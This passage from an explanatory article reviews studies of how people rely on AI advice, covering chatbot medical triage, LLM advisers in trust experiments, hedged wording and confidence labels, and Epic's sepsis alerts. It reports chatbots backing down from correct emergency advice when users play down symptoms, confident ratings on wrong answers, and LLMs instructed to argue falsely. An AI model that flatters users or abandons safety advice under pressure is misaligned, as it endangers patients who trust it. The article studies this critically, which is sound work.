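| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
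| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of correctly naming conditions were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care. Overall, participants chose the right level 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and they tended to underestimate the urgency.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably overstates the loss of accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care matters more for a patient's safety, and the models alone got it wrong 44% of the time, so they were much worse at this than at identifying conditions.

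The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with users, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole scenario. If missing facts explain that gap, users supplied enough information roughly 72% of the time. Fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included a relevant condition, so users adopted a correct suggestion at most about half the time they received one.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations, and their findings are consistent with the estimate for missing facts. In 16 of the 30, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, so at most 21 of the 30 (70%) eventually supplied enough. One user, who was playing a patient with gallstones, never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

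Two people given the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly. A nurse following a protocol would have asked the first person how the headache started. Still, the advice to lie down was a bad mistake, because a severe headache with a stiff neck is alarming enough by itself. Both the user and the model contributed to the failure.

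Someone who doesn't adopt a chatbot's correct suggestion may be failing to tell it from incorrect ones rather than underusing the aid. Skitka's monitoring aid gave its users one instruction at a time, while these chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than the chatbots at telling good suggestions from bad ones. At least one participant relied on the chatbot's tone, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". People who had used GPT-4o were also more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although it had not helped them do better.

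These participants were not ill. Each earned £2.25 for describing symptoms they had read, and some may have left out details that a person in pain would have mentioned. But real patients might be too frightened to describe their symptoms clearly, so it is hard to say which way using paid participants biases the results.

Researchers could test newer models more cheaply by having another model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Its scores across scenarios were also unrelated to people's scores. A chatbot that does well with simulated patients may therefore still do badly with people.

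### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York tested it from 9 to 11 January, when it appears to have run on gpt-5-mini. They used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They presented each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This produced 960 responses.

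In every prompt, the researchers asked the chatbot for a short explanation, one of four levels of urgency and a confidence rating. They told it to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first. They had already supplied the facts, and nobody had to act on the reply, so the study measured only the quality of the advice.

Half the vignettes had a single correct level, on which three physicians had agreed:

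| Correct level | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 35% | 65% | not possible |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48% | not possible | 52% |

In the 52% of emergency responses that were not urgent enough, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, even though some of these responses identified the danger. In one scenario, a patient with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In another, it correctly identified possible diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but still advised waiting. A doctor would know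 that ketoacidosis is an emergency and could correct the advice, but a patient might not know this and so would have no reason to doubt it.

The confidence ratings did not predict whether the advice was right in any given case. They averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found something similar in newer models. Those chatbots reported high confidence all 23 times they gave an emergency too low a triage level, but they also did so in 95.6% of their ratings overall.

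The best-known result after the 52% concerns friends or relatives who play down the symptoms. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels were acceptable, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with such a remark and 8 of 240 (3.3%) without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), but shifts were four times as common with the remark, not 11.7 times. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5, and the published figure is higher because it comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases.

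The effect on safety was also smaller than the odds ratio suggests. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and a shift between two acceptable levels is not an error. In cases with one correct level that needed care within 48 hours, the advice was not urgent enough 13.4% of the time with the remark and 17.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study does show that a remark with no new medical information can change the advice when the right answer is uncertain.

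### Why there is no single reliability figure

Skitka knew how reliable her aid was because she had scripted its messages. For ChatGPT Health, the share of missed emergencies depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers include. A reviewer of the study worried that it had so few, and Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, which they tested on 27 January:

| Emergency | Advice not urgent enough |
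|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 (16%) |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 128 (0%) |
| All six | 33 of 192 (17%) |

The 52% comes from the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios alone. Across all six scenarios, the figure is 17%, and without asthma it is 3%. None of these is the rate patients would experience, because that depends on which emergencies people bring to the chatbot. Someone having a stroke may call an ambulance instead, while someone with slowly worsening asthma seems more likely to ask a chatbot first.

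Reliability also depends on what the user types. When the right answer was to stay at home, ChatGPT Health gave overly urgent advice 95% of the time when given only symptoms and history, and 34% of the time when also given test results and other findings. Most people asking from home have no test results, so they would tend to get the less accurate advice.

Extra information can also stop a warning from appearing. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line number to users at risk of suicide. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal ones, although the results were irrelevant to the risk. Across seven such scenarios, it never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the alerts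 were inverted relative to risk. The counts only weakly support this claim, since the banner appeared in 17% of responses where the patient had identified a method and 20% where they had not. But the counts do show that users couldn't have predicted when the banner would appear.

To adjust their trust as operators did in the older experiments, patients would need to know how often the chatbot is right about their kind of complaint when it is described the way they described it. The 70% rule of thumb for simple alarms doesn't help, because the same chatbot's accuracy is well above 70% for some messages and far below it for others.

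### Does a more natural conversation help?

OpenAI objected to how the researchers tested its product. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study gave a misleading picture of how ChatGPT performs in real-world scenarios. According to Medical Economics, the company said it built ChatGPT Health for conversations over several turns, in which patients can answer follow-up questions and add context. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that an earlier study had used an older version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns.

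Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they gave the 60 vignettes to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They left out the remarks from relatives and the other variations. They used either the original wording or a version rewritten to sound like a patient, and asked the models to answer with either a letter or an ordinary reply.

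| Wording | Form of answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary reply | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style | Ordinary reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The final column covers only the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four when given the same versions, so the newer models' 17% should be compared with 25%, not 52%. With so few cases, the lower figure isn't clear evidence of improvement.

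Missed emergencies rose when the models gave ordinary replies, though they should have fallen if the artificial format had caused them. Much of the rise came from the scoring. Two LLMs sorted each reply into one of the four levels. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The LLM judges often scored this as "within 24–48 hours", which counted as a miss. Yet a patient who couldn't measure ketones would go to the emergency department if they followed this advice.

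About 60% of the ordinary replies made the advice depend on something the patient had to find out or watch for, and 37% asked a direct question. The test ended after one reply, so nobody answered these questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted answers the most important missing experiment. A physician who audited a sample of the replies disputed the test's judgment that the asthma case needed the emergency department immediately. That case accounts for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses.

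Requiring a chatbot to answer by choosing a lettered option can also hide good advice. In a smaller experiment with a different asthma scenario, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care every time when they answered in ordinary text, but chose the emergency option in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to answer with a letter.

OpenAI is therefore right that a single forced answer is a poor measure of what its product does for patients, but this doesn't show that patients are safer in a conversation. Bean's participants could send as many messages as they liked, and they chose the right level of care less often than GPT-4o or Command R+ did alone. Those models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether improvements in newer models will carry over to real users.

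Longer conversations also give users more chances to talk a chatbot out of good advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested WhatsApp triage chatbots with simulated patients. In one exchange, a chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then withdrew the warning when the user played down the symptom without adding any medical information. This single exchange with a simulated patient doesn't show how often chatbots do this. A nurse following a protocol would have less freedom to withdraw the advice, because a caller's reassurance doesn't change the answer to a question about symptoms.

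A chatbot could take on more of the nurse's role by asking for the facts before it gives advice. Google's AMIE interviewed patients this way, but they already had appointments, so the study didn't test whether AMIE could help someone decide to make one.

ChatGPT Health has also changed since January. In July 2026, OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space where users can share their medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026). Records might supply some of the facts that users leave out, such as existing conditions and past test results, but they can't show when a new headache began.

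### A tool that makes different mistakes

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that draws on retrieved medical sources. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health, and all of its misses came from vignettes without test results or other findings. Remarks that played down the symptoms made no significant difference (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88).

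OpenEvidence also gave overly urgent advice in 68.0% of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies with only slightly more false alarms, so a lower threshold for urgent care probably does not fully explain the difference. OpenEvidence may have been better at recognising these particular emergencies. But the emergencies came from only two scenarios, and a different judgment about the asthma case alone could account for most of the gap in misses.

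Overly urgent advice affects far more people than missed emergencies do. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, of whom 10 have an emergency and 500 could stay at home. At OpenEvidence's rates, about one person with an emergency would get advice that wasn't urgent enough, and 340 people would be told to seek care they didn't need. At ChatGPT Health's rates, the numbers would be about five and 324. Avoiding four missed emergencies is probably worth 16 needless appointments. However, if people notice that a chatbot nearly always tells them to see a doctor, they may start to discount its advice, as pilots did with alarms that were often false.

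OpenEvidence also declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 responses. In all 65, it had only symptoms and history, and the right answer was to stay at home or see a doctor routinely. Jia and colleagues count these refusals separately from errors. A physician who gets no answer can examine the patient or order a test, but a patient at home still has to decide whether to seek care.

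## Whether people learn that a chatbot is unreliable

In the older experiments, operators could see an aid's results, so their trust depended on how well it had performed. Chatbot users often can't see the results, and even hospital staff may not learn whether an alert was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can still work out how reliable a chatbot is.

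Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard enough that students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

The participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation. The adviser was usually an LLM (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth). The researchers told it which answer to defend and allowed it to say false things. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.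 The table shows the share of participants who ended up choosing the LLM's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Participants' confidence in their original answer | Told the correct answers? | LLM right on all of the first four | Right on half | Wrong on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Low | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Low | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | High | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
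| 3 (97 students) | High | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (140 adults) | High | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied more on the LLM if its record was better. Without this feedback, the record made no measurable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, while the first two took place at different times.

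### Was it a mistake to follow the advice?

In the third experiment, the fifth question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, so the LLM was always wrong about it. Of the students who had learned that the LLM was dependable, 67% swapped a right answer for a wrong one, so this figure does not show that feedback succeeded.

That was probably reasonable. Someone who starts with no idea of an adviser's reliability and then sees it get four answers out of four right should put the probability that its next answer is right at 5/6 (Laplace's rule of succession). If the adviser and the participant disagree, the odds that the adviser is right are the odds that the participant's own answer is wrong, multiplied by the adviser's odds of 5 to 1. This is the same calculation as for the computer and the gauges in Skitka's engine-fire questionnaire.

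The students were about 95% confident in their own answers, but 45% of the answers that people in these experiments gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Using that error rate, the odds in favor of switching were 45/55 × 5, a probability of 80%, so switching was the better choice. If the students' confidence had been accurate, the odds would have been 5/95 × 5, a probability of 21%, and they should have kept their answers. The researchers had also picked two of the first four questions because the student was confidently wrong about them, so the feedback had shown students their overconfidence.

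The students who followed the LLM that was always wrong are harder to excuse. In the first experiment, 61% of the students who had seen it fail four times out of four still adopted its next answer. The students were unsure of their own answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. But by the same rule, the LLM had only a 1/6 chance of being right, so its disagreement should have made them more confident in their original answers. Afterwards they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so their stated trust had fallen further than their reliance, as it had among Skitka's students.

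Reliance was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, people adopted the LLM's answer in 83% of disagreements on the first question, before it had any track record. This rose to 90% after four correct answers and fell to 55% after a mixed record. The pattern fits Lee and See's finding that bad behaviour affects trust more than good behaviour, but reliance had little room to rise, and the LLM argued for the correct answer more often in the first conversation than in the last. Correcting for that difference gives a rise from 74% to 90%, so a good record may also have increased reliance.

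### Bare hints and human advisers

Half the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a hint, a message stating the LLM's answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them adopted that answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. With feedback, students followed the hint 25% of the time if the earlier hints had been right and 6% if they had been wrong. The odds of following it were therefore about five times higher after correct hints. For conversations the odds were nearly eight times higher, but the two effects did not differ significantly. People may therefore learn whether a chatbot is reliable much as they learn whether a simple alarm is. Conversation seems to make the advice more persuasive whether or not the chatbot is reliable.

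In the fourth experiment, some people had another participant as their adviser instead of GPT-5. Across all five conversations, people advised by GPT-5 ended up with its answer 83% of the time, while those advised by a human ended up with that person's answer 65% of the time. On the fifth question, people followed a human adviser 51% of the time if the adviser's first four answers had been right and 45% of the time if the adviser's record was mixed, which was not a significant difference.

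This is weak evidence that people trust machines more than they trust other people. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own original answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the LLM's. Even when defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the LLM. Someone who learned that such an adviser had been right could still have noticed that the explanation was poor. It would be more useful to compare the LLM with a nurse on an advice line.

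### What participants had no chance to learn from

People can sometimes judge an adviser without being told the answers, by noticing how often it agrees with what they already know. If a person is right with probability p and the adviser with probability r, and their errors on two-choice questions are independent, then:

chance of agreement = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)

Someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a perfect adviser 80% of the time and with an adviser that is always wrong 20% of the time, a difference they would soon notice. But someone who is right half the time will agree with any adviser half the time. Jones and colleagues created this situation by choosing initial questions that each participant had answered half right and half wrong. Earlier studies, with human advisers who gave estimates or simple choices, had found that people could learn an adviser's quality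 without feedback. One way they might have done so was by noticing how often the adviser agreed with them, which this design made uninformative.

The result without feedback therefore concerns questions that people answer no better than by guessing. Much of what people ask chatbots may be like this, but a doctor's questions about a familiar disease are not.

In the second experiment, the students ended up agreeing with the always-right LLM in 83% of early disagreements and with the always-wrong one in 53%. They resisted some of the false arguments, at least on questions where they felt sure of their answers. But when they reached a question they were unsure about, they followed both LLMs equally.

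The sessions were also short, with conversations in the first experiment averaging just over a minute. No participants were paid more for correct answers, and the only ones who received no feedback were students. An LLM instructed to defend a false claim may do so more persistently than a chatbot that has made a mistake.

### Hedged wording

If people learn the truth late or never, the chatbot itself could warn them when an answer is doubtful. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest kind of warning in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. In September 2023, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Most also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had given that July, half of which were wrong. For two groups, the researchers added a hedge to half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or in an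 impersonal form ("It's not clear, but").

| Participants' accuracy | No AI | AI, no hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |
| Overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. People with no AI were at least as accurate as any other group, and they finished faster than people who saw unhedged answers. About 93% of the people with no AI searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. Searching less when an AI answer is available is close to the original meaning of automation bias.

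The hedges appeared at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They helped because they made people more suspicious of an unreliable AI. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 4 points when the AI was right. At those rates, random hedging would stop helping once an AI was right about 70% of the time, and would lower accuracy by 2 or 3 points with an AI that was right 90% of the time. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that the benefit wouldn't carry over to a much better chatbot unless its hedges were informative.

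Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and hedges 15, including 8 of the wrong ones. A hedged answer then has a 53% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 2%, so a reader knows which answers most need checking. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that LLMs can't yet express uncertainty this reliably and tend to sound confident by default.

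Even an informative hedge such as "I'm not sure" doesn't state a probability that anyone could check. Some expressions are more precise than others. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a review of 20 studies in which people broadly agreed on what most expressions of probability meant, but not on "possible". Negative wording also produced less precise estimates. A developer could therefore reserve "very likely" for answers that are right at a known rate. The phrase would still be vaguer than a number, but users could learn roughly what it meant.

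### Labels and percentages

People don't agree on what confidence percentages measure. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used AI. Some took a confidence figure as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its work, a belief that gives users little reason to check it themselves. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

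The same researchers then showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some saw a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. Others saw no indicator. The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right, so the experiment tests how people react to an indicator, not whether a calibrated one would help them.

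People reacted very little to the chatbot's stated confidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, even though a stated confidence of 30%, taken literally, means the answer is probably wrong. Percentages showed no clear advantage over words. People also rated correct answers only 0.15 points higher than incorrect ones on average, although one incorrect answer recommended starting a blood-pressure drug at five times the correct dose and another advised watering a snake plant every day.

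Then the researchers revealed whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by about half a point if it was right. The differences between indicators disappeared, as one would expect, since people who know whether an answer is right no longer need an indicator. However, these were ratings of a single screenshot, and nobody had to act on them.

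More detailed warnings can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. Marking uncertainty in the relations within the answer made people less likely to click links or search the web, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

### Sources and second answers

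Sources let people check whether an answer is right, which a confidence label does not. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with 16 people who answered three questions each with ChatGPT-4o in June 2024. They agreed with its first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. On a question about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT used the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected it. Over the whole study, people reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. But in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

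A later, larger experiment used eight factual questions and a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its answers included explanations and whether they included links to sources. According to a summary by Warren and colleagues, including sources made people more confident, and people who opened them were better at judging when to rely on the chatbot. This better judgement may be partly because careful people are more likely to open links.

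People also notice when a chatbot contradicts itself. ChatGPT told one of the 16 participants that Tesla had launched its first car in 2008, then changed the year to 2006. The participant got the right answer after three more rounds of questions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier work in which people responded largely to whether an LLM's answers were consistent and less to whether they were correct.

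How useful disagreement is depends on how far the errors overlap. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly:

| Overlap in their errors | How often they disagree | Chance they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent | 18% | 99% |
| Half of each one's errors shared | 10% | 94% |
| All errors shared | 0% | 90% |

When chatbots disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is a good reason to check. Agreement is harder to interpret, because users don't know which row of the table they are in. The same uncertainty applies to the warnings that Qazi and colleagues built from three models' ratings. Comparing several chatbots was also one of the least common ways of checking an answer in a survey of 1,000 US users by Warren and colleagues.

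Asking the same chatbot to defend its answer may reveal less as models improve. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, LLMs backed down in 8% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they defended a right one. Backing down was therefore a strong sign that the answer was wrong. But only GPT-4.5 ever backed down. GPT-5 did not do so in any of its 702 conversations, although the researchers had by then dropped the questions that caused the most trouble.

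### Evidence that people treat chatbots like other aids

In a January 2024 experiment, 199 US residents answered three obscure trivia questions with advice either written by ChatGPT or taken from the text snippets at the top of Google's search results. They earned a little for each correct answer and lost a little for each wrong one. Participants trusted and followed both kinds of advice about equally. They also learned from feedback. Those who had just seen their source give a wrong answer rated it 4.20 out of 7 on the next question, compared with 4.66 for those who had seen it give a correct one.

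This result supports the older finding that people's trust in an aid depends on its past performance, but it doesn't contradict Jones and colleagues, who also found that people learn from feedback. Participants read fixed text and didn't know which kind of AI had produced it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about conversation, which made the biggest difference between an LLM and a bare hint.

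*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) presents a more direct challenge. It draws on users' own accounts and describes people gradually adjusting their trust through practical experience. Five short conversations can't rule out such learning, especially for someone who asks a chatbot for computer code and sees at once whether it runs. But users' accounts are better evidence of trust than of reliance. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback reported more errors from the always-wrong LLM than from the always-right one but followed both equally often.

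Self-confidence seems to matter with chatbots as it did with earlier automation. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people in early 2024 to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and offered them advice from GPT-4. People requested advice for 81% of the plans. They were more likely to request it, and copied it more closely, the more confidence they had in the AI and the less they had in themselves.

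The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice. The missing step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who took the advice and 30% of those by people who declined it. That looks like an omission error, but people chose whether to take the advice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Plans by people who took the advice were more complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for people who declined it.

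In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or none. Seeing the advice raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. In the older experiments, trust rose when operators saw an aid perform well, but here using the AI was enough to raise it.

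## Alerts for sepsis and cardiac arrest

Hospital staff usually have much more to go on than an AI alert, whereas people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know may have only its answer. When an alert warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, staff also have the patient's pulse and blood pressure, laboratory results, a hospital protocol, a colleague's opinion and their own view of the patient. These sources can conflict, and staff often have no fixed rule for which to believe. Even a correct alert is useless if it only repeats what staff already know.

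### How a record becomes an alert

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about a patient and turns the total into a score. Scaled to run from 0 to 100, such a formula looks like this:

score = 100 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an item in the record, such as a heart rate or a prescription for antibiotics, and each w is a weight that the developers estimated from past patients. The software recalculated the score every 15 to 20 minutes and showed an alert when it reached the hospital's chosen threshold. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 and that the University of Michigan's hospital used 6.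 With a threshold of 6, a patient with successive scores of 2.1, 1.3, 3.2, 4.0 and 13.4 would trigger an alert at the fifth score.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by researchers at Michigan, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 843 of the 6,971 patients it flagged (about 12%) had sepsis, slightly less than double the 7% rate across all hospitalisations.

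The model looks even less useful when compared with what clinicians were already doing. Of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find one such patient.

The model's AUROC was 0.63, meaning there was a 63% chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis, which identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that mattered to patients.

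### Alerts that repeat a doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis may order a blood culture and a lactate test and start antibiotics before any results come back. If the model's inputs include those orders, its score can rise because the doctor is already worried. A doctor who then treats the alert as independent evidence counts the same suspicion twice. Chatbots can also echo their users, but those users know what they typed, while a doctor may not know that the software used the orders.

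Kamran and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing which of the model's scores they counted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
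|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians' first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 5% in the last row equals the share of all patients who had sepsis, so an alert that came before clinicians had acted gave them no information about whether the patient had sepsis.

Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspects that some of the data the model uses encode clinicians' suspicion, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). A commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), goes further, concluding that the model had "learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". The study doesn't quite support that conclusion, because early scores also rest on less data. The typical record held 22 orders when clinicians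 first acted and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If timing alone would have lowered the AUROC of Epic's model by the same 0.09, the model's use of orders explains only the other 0.06 of its fall.

*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Epic's reply that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and published positive effects on patients. Even an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion could help, because the nurse who has to give the antibiotics may not know that the doctor is worried. But staff would then need to treat the alert as a message from a colleague, not as a second opinion.

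### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each built to correct errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can tune the model to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write that the first version's likely faults included using antibiotics as an input, and that the second version addressed earlier concerns about method. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

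Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the new and old versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians' first order, the new version's AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, the new version typically flagged the patient 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the hospital. The harsh findings of 2021 and 2024 therefore don't describe Epic's current model, though they still matter to hospitals that run the old one.

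Without a blood count, the new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit, so the researchers had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so one hospital's threshold could work poorly at another.

Most alerts are still false, though the proportion depends on whether one counts patients or individual alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that 14.5% of the patients flagged by the new version developed sepsis. But the software scores each patient repeatedly, and only about 4% of the individual alerts were correct. Someone describing the software could quote either figure. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours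 after the first would greatly reduce the number of alerts but leave most of them false.

### What counts as sepsis

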